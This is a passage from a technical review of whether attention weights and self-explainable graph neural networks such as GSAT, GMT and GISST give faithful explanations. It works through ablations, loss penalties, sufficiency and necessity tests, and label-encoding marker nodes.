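A test can mislead because of how much it removes, even when the baseline is sensible. Panagiotaki and colleagues tested attention in SEM-GAT, a network that estimates how a car has moved between two lidar scans, which are clouds of laser-measured points. SEM-GAT proposes pairs of matching points and gives each pair an attention weight. The calculation that aligns the two clouds uses these weights directly, so attention has a clear role in the output.

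The researchers averaged the attention weights for each class of object, such as poles, pavements and fences, over each of eleven drives. Then they either removed the points of the top classes from the input or set their attention weights to zero in the last layer. They defined the network's error as the sum of its rotation error in degrees and its translation error in metres, and compared the change in error with the shift in the attention distribution. For single classes, they found a strong linear relation between the change and the shift, which they took as proof that attention weights indicate importance.

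That inference is weak. Removing a class that matters to the network changes both the attention and the error, but so does removing a class with many points, whatever its average weight. Removing individual classes also had nearly equal effects. On the first drive, removing the points of the first, second and third most attended classes changed the error by 0.0199, 0.0200 and 0.0202. Panagiotaki and colleagues say the first class had the largest effect there, but the third had a slightly larger effect in their reported results. They acknowledge that the single classes show no clear order, and attribute this to the classes' similar weights.

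Comparing groups of classes gives attention more support. Removing the three top classes together changed the error more than removing three random classes on eight of the nine drives with results for both. On two other drives, the network could no longer estimate the motion once the top classes were gone. But the groups probably differed in size. On one drive where removing the top classes had a much larger effect, the random classes were bicycles, other vehicles and traffic signs, which usually occupy few points. Removing the random classes had the larger effect on only one drive, where they were vegetation, tree trunks and terrain.

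On four of the nine drives, removing the three top classes together changed the error less than removing any one of them alone, so the change in error does not simply grow with the amount of useful information removed. The test that zeroes the attention weights has no usable baseline, because its column for random classes repeats the figures for corner points, apparently by mistake.

### Whether attention should be stable

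Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, judge attention by a different criterion: small changes to a graph should not alter it much. They selected a few nodes at random, attached extra edges and new neighbours to them, and measured how much the attention weights and predictions changed. Their proposed remedy, FGAI, trains the attention to roughly match the original network's top neighbours and predictions, and to keep both steady when the attention weights are disturbed. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025; the figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The table shows F1 scores before and after the change to the graph.

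| Dataset | GAT, before | GAT, after | GAT with FGAI, before | GAT with FGAI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Amazon-CS | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ogbn-arXiv | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The ordinary GAT is fragile and FGAI is much more robust, but this doesn't show that the ordinary GAT's attention was unfaithful. When a network's predictions collapse, it is probably using its input differently, so a faithful explanation ought to change too. Attention that stayed the same while the predictions changed would be more suspicious. The results on ogbn-arXiv, a large citation network, come close to this. The ordinary GAT lost nearly all its accuracy and FGAI lost none, yet the shift in attention was only about 10% larger for the ordinary GAT.

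Stability is also easy to achieve in a useless network. A GAT with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, had an F1 score of 0.07 on ogbn-arXiv both before and after the change. Hu and colleagues therefore require good predictions as well, but their definition doesn't require the weights to match the effect of each neighbour. Since FGAI has to keep the original network's top neighbours, it would also keep any mistakes in how that network ranked them.

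In a separate test, Hu and colleagues ranked all the edges in a graph by attention, deleted up to half of them from the top or from the bottom, and counted how many of the originally correct nodes the network still classified correctly. On unaltered graphs, deleting the most attended edges did far more harm than deleting the least attended ones, for every architecture and training method they tried. But after an attack that injected nodes into Amazon-Photo, deleting the least attended edges made the ordinary GAT and GATv2 more accurate, which they call a complete loss of interpretability. If edges with little attention were lowering accuracy, then low attention no longer indicated low influence.

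The success on unaltered graphs is less informative than it looks, because the ranking compares weights from different softmaxes. Suppose attention is even, and a graph has one node with 100 incoming edges and 50 nodes with two each. Each edge into the hub has a weight of 0.01, and each of the others has a weight of 0.5. Deleting the bottom half of the edges leaves one node without neighbours, while deleting the top half does this to fifty nodes. The test would show far more harm from deleting highly weighted edges, even though the network had learned no preference among neighbours. Deleting the same share of edges around every node would remove this effect.

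## Models trained so that attention selects the evidence

Ordinary training rewards correct predictions however the network reaches them, and the resulting attention weights have a mixed record as explanations. Supervised and weakly supervised attention can do better, but they need importance labels or another network's leave-one-out scores. Self-explainable GNNs instead use a detector to score the nodes or edges of a graph and a classifier to predict from the high-scoring part. If the classifier can use nothing else, the scores should show what the prediction depends on.

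Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, accept that ordinary graph attention seems unable to provide reliable explanations. Their alternative, graph stochastic attention (GSAT), randomly removes parts of the graph during training, so the network incurs a penalty to keep the parts it needs.

### Keeping edges at random

GSAT first runs a GNN over the whole graph. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the edge's two nodes and computes a probability $p_{uv}$ of keeping the edge. These probabilities need not sum to one, which avoids the problems of softmax normalisation. In each training pass, GSAT keeps or drops each edge at random according to its probability, and the same GNN makes its prediction from the remaining graph. Training uses a smooth approximation to the keep-or-drop choice, because the choice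 itself has no useful gradient.

The loss, leaving out a constant, is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{(u,v)\in E} c(p_{uv})\Big],$$

where the penalty for an edge with probability $p$ is

$$c(p)=p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)-p\log r-(1-p)\log(1-r).$$

Here $G_S$ is the randomly reduced graph, $Y$ is the correct answer and $r$ is a fixed rate. The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second pulls every probability towards $r$. Miao and colleagues set $\beta$ to one divided by the number of edges, which makes the second term an average over edges. They start $r$ at 0.9 and lower it in steps to 0.7 for most datasets and 0.5 for two of them. With $r$ at 0.7, one edge adds the following to the sum:

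| Probability of keeping the edge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Suppose the task is to detect whether a graph contains a triangle, and half the training graphs do. If GSAT keeps each edge of the five-node graph with probability 0.7, the penalty is zero, but all three sides of the triangle are kept only 34% of the time ($0.7^3$). The rest of the time, the graph looks like one without a triangle. If the triangle is the only clue, the average prediction loss can't fall below about 0.56. Raising the probability of the three sides to 1 removes that loss but adds a penalty of $3 \times 0.36/5$, or about 0.21, for each graph with a triangle. The other two edges don't help the prediction, so they stay at 0.7. GSAT's explanation is the set of edges whose probabilities have risen towards 1.

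Attention on the irrelevant edges does not fall to zero, because the penalty for always dropping an edge is over three times the penalty for always keeping it. These edges remain in 70% of the training passes, so the penalty makes their information unreliable but does not remove it.

### Agreement with the labels

The table shows how well GSAT's scores matched the importance labels, as AUCs in percent. GSAT's underlying network is a GIN in the first column of results and PNA, which combines several ways of aggregating messages, in the second. All the competing methods used a GIN.

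| Dataset | GSAT with GIN | GSAT with PNA | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.7 | 93.8 | 92.5 (GraphMask) |
| Mutag | 99.6 | 99.1 | 91.0 (IB-subgraph) |
| MNIST-75sp | 83.4 | 84.7 | 73.1 (GraphMask) |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.5 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 78.2 (DIR) |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.7 | 74.1 | 86.9 | 77.7 (DIR) |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 72.3 (PGExplainer) |

On MNIST-75sp, Miao and colleagues used the version of GSAT that gives each node a probability and keeps an edge only if it keeps both endpoints. Fine-tuning an already trained PNA raised the AUC to 88.5. GSAT's results varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for the GIN over ten runs. Knyazev and colleagues' unsupervised attention had a similar mean, 78, but a standard deviation of 31. The means are not strictly comparable, because the networks differ and Knyazev and colleagues' score includes noisy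 images, but GSAT seems to depend much less on a favorable initialization.

Spurious-Motif tests whether a network can ignore a misleading clue. Each graph has one of three motifs, which determines its class, attached to one of three kinds of base graph. In training, the base matches the motif with a probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In testing, the pairing is random. Miao and colleagues used this dataset to check which parts of GSAT matter. These are the AUCs with a GIN:

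| Random sampling | Penalty | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| Yes | No | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| No | Yes | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| No | No | 60.6 | 66.2 |

The penalty helps only with sampling. Without sampling, $p_{uv}$ simply multiplies the message, and later layers can make up for a message that is always 30% weaker. The penalty can pull useful edges to 0.7 with little harm to the prediction, which would explain why the penalty alone made the scores worse. With sampling, an edge at 0.7 is missing in three passes out of ten, and no later layer can recover it. The differences are smaller for PNA, where the complete method scored 88.7 at the 0.9 setting and the other three scored about 80.

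The predictions on Spurious-Motif give less support to the idea that the network uses what its attention selects. At the 0.9 setting, GSAT with PNA had an AUC of 88.7 but classified only 57% of the test graphs correctly, compared with 61% for PNA without GSAT. The motif alone determines the class, so a network that found the motif and used only the motif should do much better. Either GSAT's classifier could not tell the motifs apart or the base graph still influenced it, and an AUC against the labels can't distinguish between these two explanations.

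### The average graph and the average prediction

GSAT's probabilities describe a lottery over subgraphs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, argue that the prediction should therefore be an average over that lottery,

$$F(\alpha;G)=\sum_{G_c\subseteq G} f(G_c)\prod_{e\in G_c}\alpha_e\prod_{e\notin G_c}(1-\alpha_e),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\alpha_e$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$. A graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ such subgraphs, which is more than a million for 20 edges. According to Chen and colleagues, GSAT and similar networks instead run the classifier once on a "soft" graph that contains every edge, with each message multiplied by its edge's probability. This gives the prediction for the average graph, which generally differs from the average prediction.

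Suppose a classifier outputs $\max(0, a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if a particular edge is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is positive only when both edges are present. If each edge is included independently with probability 0.5, both are present in a quarter of the subgraphs, so the average output is 0.25. On the soft graph, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and the output is 0, so the pair has no effect on the prediction even though it would affect the output in some of the subgraphs.

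Chen and colleagues proved that the mismatch occurs even in linear networks with more than one layer. In two layers, for example, a message can go out along an edge and come back. If the edge has a probability of 0.7 and the same weight in both directions, the round trip is possible in 70% of the subgraphs, but the soft graph multiplies the message by 0.7 twice, for a factor of 0.49.

To measure the effect on explanations, Chen and colleagues introduced counterfactual fidelity, which is how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the selected subgraph. Existing networks scored low. To address this, they proposed the Graph Multilinear neT (GMT), which is trained in two stages. The first stage samples subgraphs and averages the classifier's predictions for them, so the detector learns from an estimate of the true average. The second trains a new classifier to work with that detector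 without sampling. They report improvements of up to 10% over the best earlier methods in both interpretability and generalization across 12 benchmarks.

GMT brings the prediction closer to the average over subgraphs sampled using the edge probabilities, but it doesn't stop the network from using edges outside the explanation. Under GSAT's penalty, an irrelevant edge with a probability of 0.7 is in 70% of those subgraphs, so it can affect the average even when the average is computed exactly.

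### What sufficiency and necessity require

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, split faithfulness into two requirements. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the network's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output. For a network that detects triangles, nodes 1, 2 and 3 of the five-node graph are a strictly sufficient explanation only if the output stays the same however nodes 4 and 5 are changed.

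Real explanations are rarely perfect, so the paper also defines degrees of both. Let $R$ be the explanation, $C$ the rest of the graph, and $d$ a measure of how far two sets of predicted class probabilities differ. Then

$$\text{Suf}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}\big[d(p_\theta(\cdot\mid G),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid G'))\big],\qquad \text{Nec}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\big[d(p_\theta(\cdot\mid G),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid G'))\big].$$

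Graphs drawn from $p_R$ keep the explanation and change the rest, while graphs drawn from $p_C$ do the opposite. A good explanation has a small $\text{Suf}$ and a large $\text{Nec}$. The paper converts these to $e^{-\text{Suf}}$ and $1-e^{-\text{Nec}}$, so that higher is better for both, and takes their harmonic mean as the degree of faithfulness. If the converted scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.33, compared with an average of 0.55. An explanation that includes nearly everything is sufficient but mostly unnecessary, so the harmonic mean keeps it from scoring well.

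The result depends on which changes $p_R$ and $p_C$ allow. When Azzolin and colleagues measured sufficiency by both deleting edges and replacing the rest of the graph with material from another graph, GSAT scored 78 and another network, LECI, scored 81. When they only deleted edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, but they also prove that two choices of allowed changes can give results that differ by the whole range of $d$.

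A more basic flaw in common tests of necessity is that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't lower its score, because the tests delete the whole explanation or a fixed share of its edges. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If only one edge matters, deleting one edge at random always removes it from an explanation that contains nothing else, but removes it only a tenth of the time from an explanation that also contains nine irrelevant edges. For GSAT on one motif dataset, an older test gave the top 30% and the top 90% of edges nearly the same score, 18 and 21, while the new test gave them 54 and 34.

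Strict faithfulness is useless for many ordinary networks. The paper proves that if a network is injective, meaning its vectors preserve every difference between graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. The proof does not apply to self-explainable networks, which can in principle have small, strictly faithful explanations.

### Measurements on self-explainable networks

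Those explanations sometimes do no better than random ones. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations from several self-explainable networks with random subgraphs of the same size. GISST, which learns attention scores under a penalty for using too many edges and features, was the network most similar to GSAT. The table shows how often a prediction changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, first when the network received only the explanation (lower is better) and then when the explanation was removed (higher is better).

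| Dataset | GISST alone | Random alone | Without GISST's part | Without random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Ba2Motif | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| BaMS | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

GISST's explanations were better than random subgraphs by both tests on MUTAG and BaMS, and worse by both on BBBP, a set of molecules classified by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. The scores are averages over five runs with standard deviations as high as 0.25, so most of the gaps are too small to rely on. But an explanation that is supposed to be faithful by design should clearly beat random subgraphs, which are an easy baseline.

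Another network, PIGNN+P, did far worse. It compares parts of a graph with learned examples, and it classified every Ba2Motif graph correctly. But removing its explanations changed the correctness of only 1% of predictions, compared with 50% for removing random subgraphs. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that explanations from this kind of network may be faithful to the learned examples but lose accuracy when translated into nodes and edges. That reason doesn't apply to GISST, which scores edges directly. As with other deletion tests, some of the changes may occur because the remaining graphs are unlike those used in training, and the comparison with random subgraphs only partly corrects for this.

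### How unselected nodes reach the prediction

Azzolin and colleagues looked for the cause in the architecture. They list four conditions that keep information outside the explanation from reaching the classifier, and note which of these common networks meet. RAGE, listed in the table, is another self-explainable network.

| Condition | Leak if the condition fails | GSAT | GISST | RAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
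| Unselected parts have a score of exactly zero | Weakened messages still arrive | No | No | No |
| The readout uses only selected nodes | Unselected nodes add their own vectors | No | No | No |
| The classifier starts from the original features | The detector's vectors already include features of unselected neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Messages pass only between neighbours | Distant nodes exchange information, for example through an extra node joined to all the others | Optional | Yes | Yes |

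The readout condition matters a great deal on a task like Colors. GSAT's sampling removes edges but not nodes, so an ordinary sum over all nodes still includes every green node. The network could then count the green nodes perfectly with every edge at 0.7. The penalty would be zero and the explanation would score all edges the same, even though the output depended entirely on the green nodes.

The earlier network could keep only node 3 because that node's vector already contained the green count. Starting from the original features prevents this. Azzolin and colleagues tested this on CIGA, a network for data that differ between training and use. Giving its classifier the original features raised faithfulness from 38 to 49 on a motif task.

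They also added missing conditions to GSAT and RAGE. Each cell gives accuracy and then faithfulness, both out of 100.

| Network | BaMS | Motif2 | Motif-Size | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 100, 35 | 92, 61 | 90, 60 | 79, 27 |
| GSAT, selective readout | 100, 35 | 92, 63 | 90, 65 | 80, 33 |
| GSAT, exact zeros | 98, 21 | 53, 24 | 54, 22 | 71, 31 |
| RAGE | 96, 33 | 83, 64 | 74, 63 | 82, 33 |
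| RAGE, exact zeros | 97, 46 | 85, 65 | 78, 65 | 84, 46 |

A selective readout improved GSAT slightly on three datasets without reducing accuracy. Exact zeros helped RAGE but hurt GSAT badly on the two motif tasks, where even training accuracy fell to around 50%. Azzolin and colleagues note that gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros. Setting an edge's weight to zero blocks the gradient that would reach the detector through that edge, so a detector that wrongly drops an edge gets little signal to correct the mistake. This resembles the way bad initializations persisted in Knyazev and colleagues' attention models.

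None of these changes brought faithfulness near 100. Azzolin and colleagues point to the detector as a cause. The detector reads the whole graph, so changing an unselected node can make it select a different explanation. The classifier then receives a different input and may give a different answer, even if it meets all four conditions.

### A selection that encodes the answer

Because the detector is free to choose which nodes to select, its explanation can be meaningless. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task called RBGV, in which the network has to predict whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which don't affect the answer. A detector can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the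 green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to learn that violet means yes and green means no.

This network is always right, and its classifier uses only the selected node, but the explanation omits the red and blue nodes, which decide the answer. The green and violet nodes could swap roles without affecting accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several self-explainable networks, including GSAT and a version of GMT, can reach the best possible loss in this way if every graph contains a suitable marker node for each class.

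GSAT's penalty can favour such a code. Suppose a graph has 20 red and blue nodes, the penalty applies to nodes and $r$ is 0.7. Keeping all 20 for certain, so that the classifier can count them, gives a penalty of $20 \times 0.357$, or about 7.1. Keeping one marker for certain, dropping the other and leaving every other node with a 0.7 probability of being kept gives a penalty of $0.357 + 1.204$, or about 1.6, however large the graph is. This calculation applies the penalty formula to RBGV and is not from either paper.

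It also shows the limits of a guarantee in the GSAT paper. Miao and colleagues proved that selecting the relevant subgraph $G^*$ maximises

$$I(G_S;Y)-\beta I(G_S;G)$$

for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The proof assumes that $G^*$ determines the label and that, apart from independent noise, the label also determines $G^*$. But it doesn't rule out other selections that do equally well. Without noise, a marker that encodes the label scores $(1-\beta)H(Y)$, where $H$ is entropy, the information needed to specify something. The relevant subgraph scores $H(Y)-\beta H(G^*)$. If the label determines $G^*$, the two entropies are equal and the scores tie. On RBGV, many arrangements of red and blue nodes share a label, so $H(G^*)$ is larger than $H(Y)$ and the marker wins for any positive $\beta$.

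Existing faithfulness tests can miss these codes. Removing the marker changes the classifier's output, so the explanation passes as necessary. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes. Blue nodes then don't outnumber red ones, so the detector selects green again and the explanation passes as sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds many different subsets of the remaining graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. If a subset includes blue nodes but no red ones, the answer changes from no to yes, which reveals the code. EST cannot detect irrelevant nodes added to a good explanation, and it may reject a faithful explanation because a reduced graph is unlike those the network was trained on. When networks were deliberately trained to give misleading explanations, EST rejected many that other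 tests accepted.

Codes can also arise in ordinary training. The table shows results for GSAT and SMGNN, another self-explainable network, after Azzolin and colleagues adjusted both models' settings to encourage small explanations. The last column gives the percentage of explanations for which EST found a subset that changed the predicted class.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | AUC against labels | Rejected by EST |
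|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100 | – | 59 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99 | – | 87 |
| MNIST-75sp | GSAT | 95 | 82.5 | 2 |
| MNIST-75sp | SMGNN | 87 | 43.2 | 99.5 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 81 | – | 65 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84 | – | 0 |

In the paper's examples, SMGNN selected green and violet nodes on RBGV and background patches on MNIST-75sp. Its AUC on MNIST-75sp was 43, which is below chance, although it recognised 87% of the digits. On MUTAG, GSAT highlighted single atoms, which reveal little about the class, rather than whole chemical groups.

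GSAT did much better on MNIST-75sp. Its AUC of 82.5 is close to the 83.4 in the original paper, and removing patches outside the explanation rarely changed the predicted digit. This is the best evidence here that GSAT's attention can match both the labels and what the network uses. The perfect result on SST2P, a set of sentences classified by sentiment, is much weaker evidence because GSAT selected the entire sentence. A user can't predict from GSAT's loss which of these outcomes training will produce.

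One possible remedy is to have a simpler model handle the part of a task that subgraphs explain badly. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) adds a linear classifier alongside a self-explainable GNN. On TopoFeature, a task that combines a motif with a minimum-count rule, the linear classifier can apply the rule while the GNN detects the motif. In some settings this raised the paper's faithfulness ratio almost tenfold. It made no clear difference on GOODMotif, where a linear rule has no advantage.
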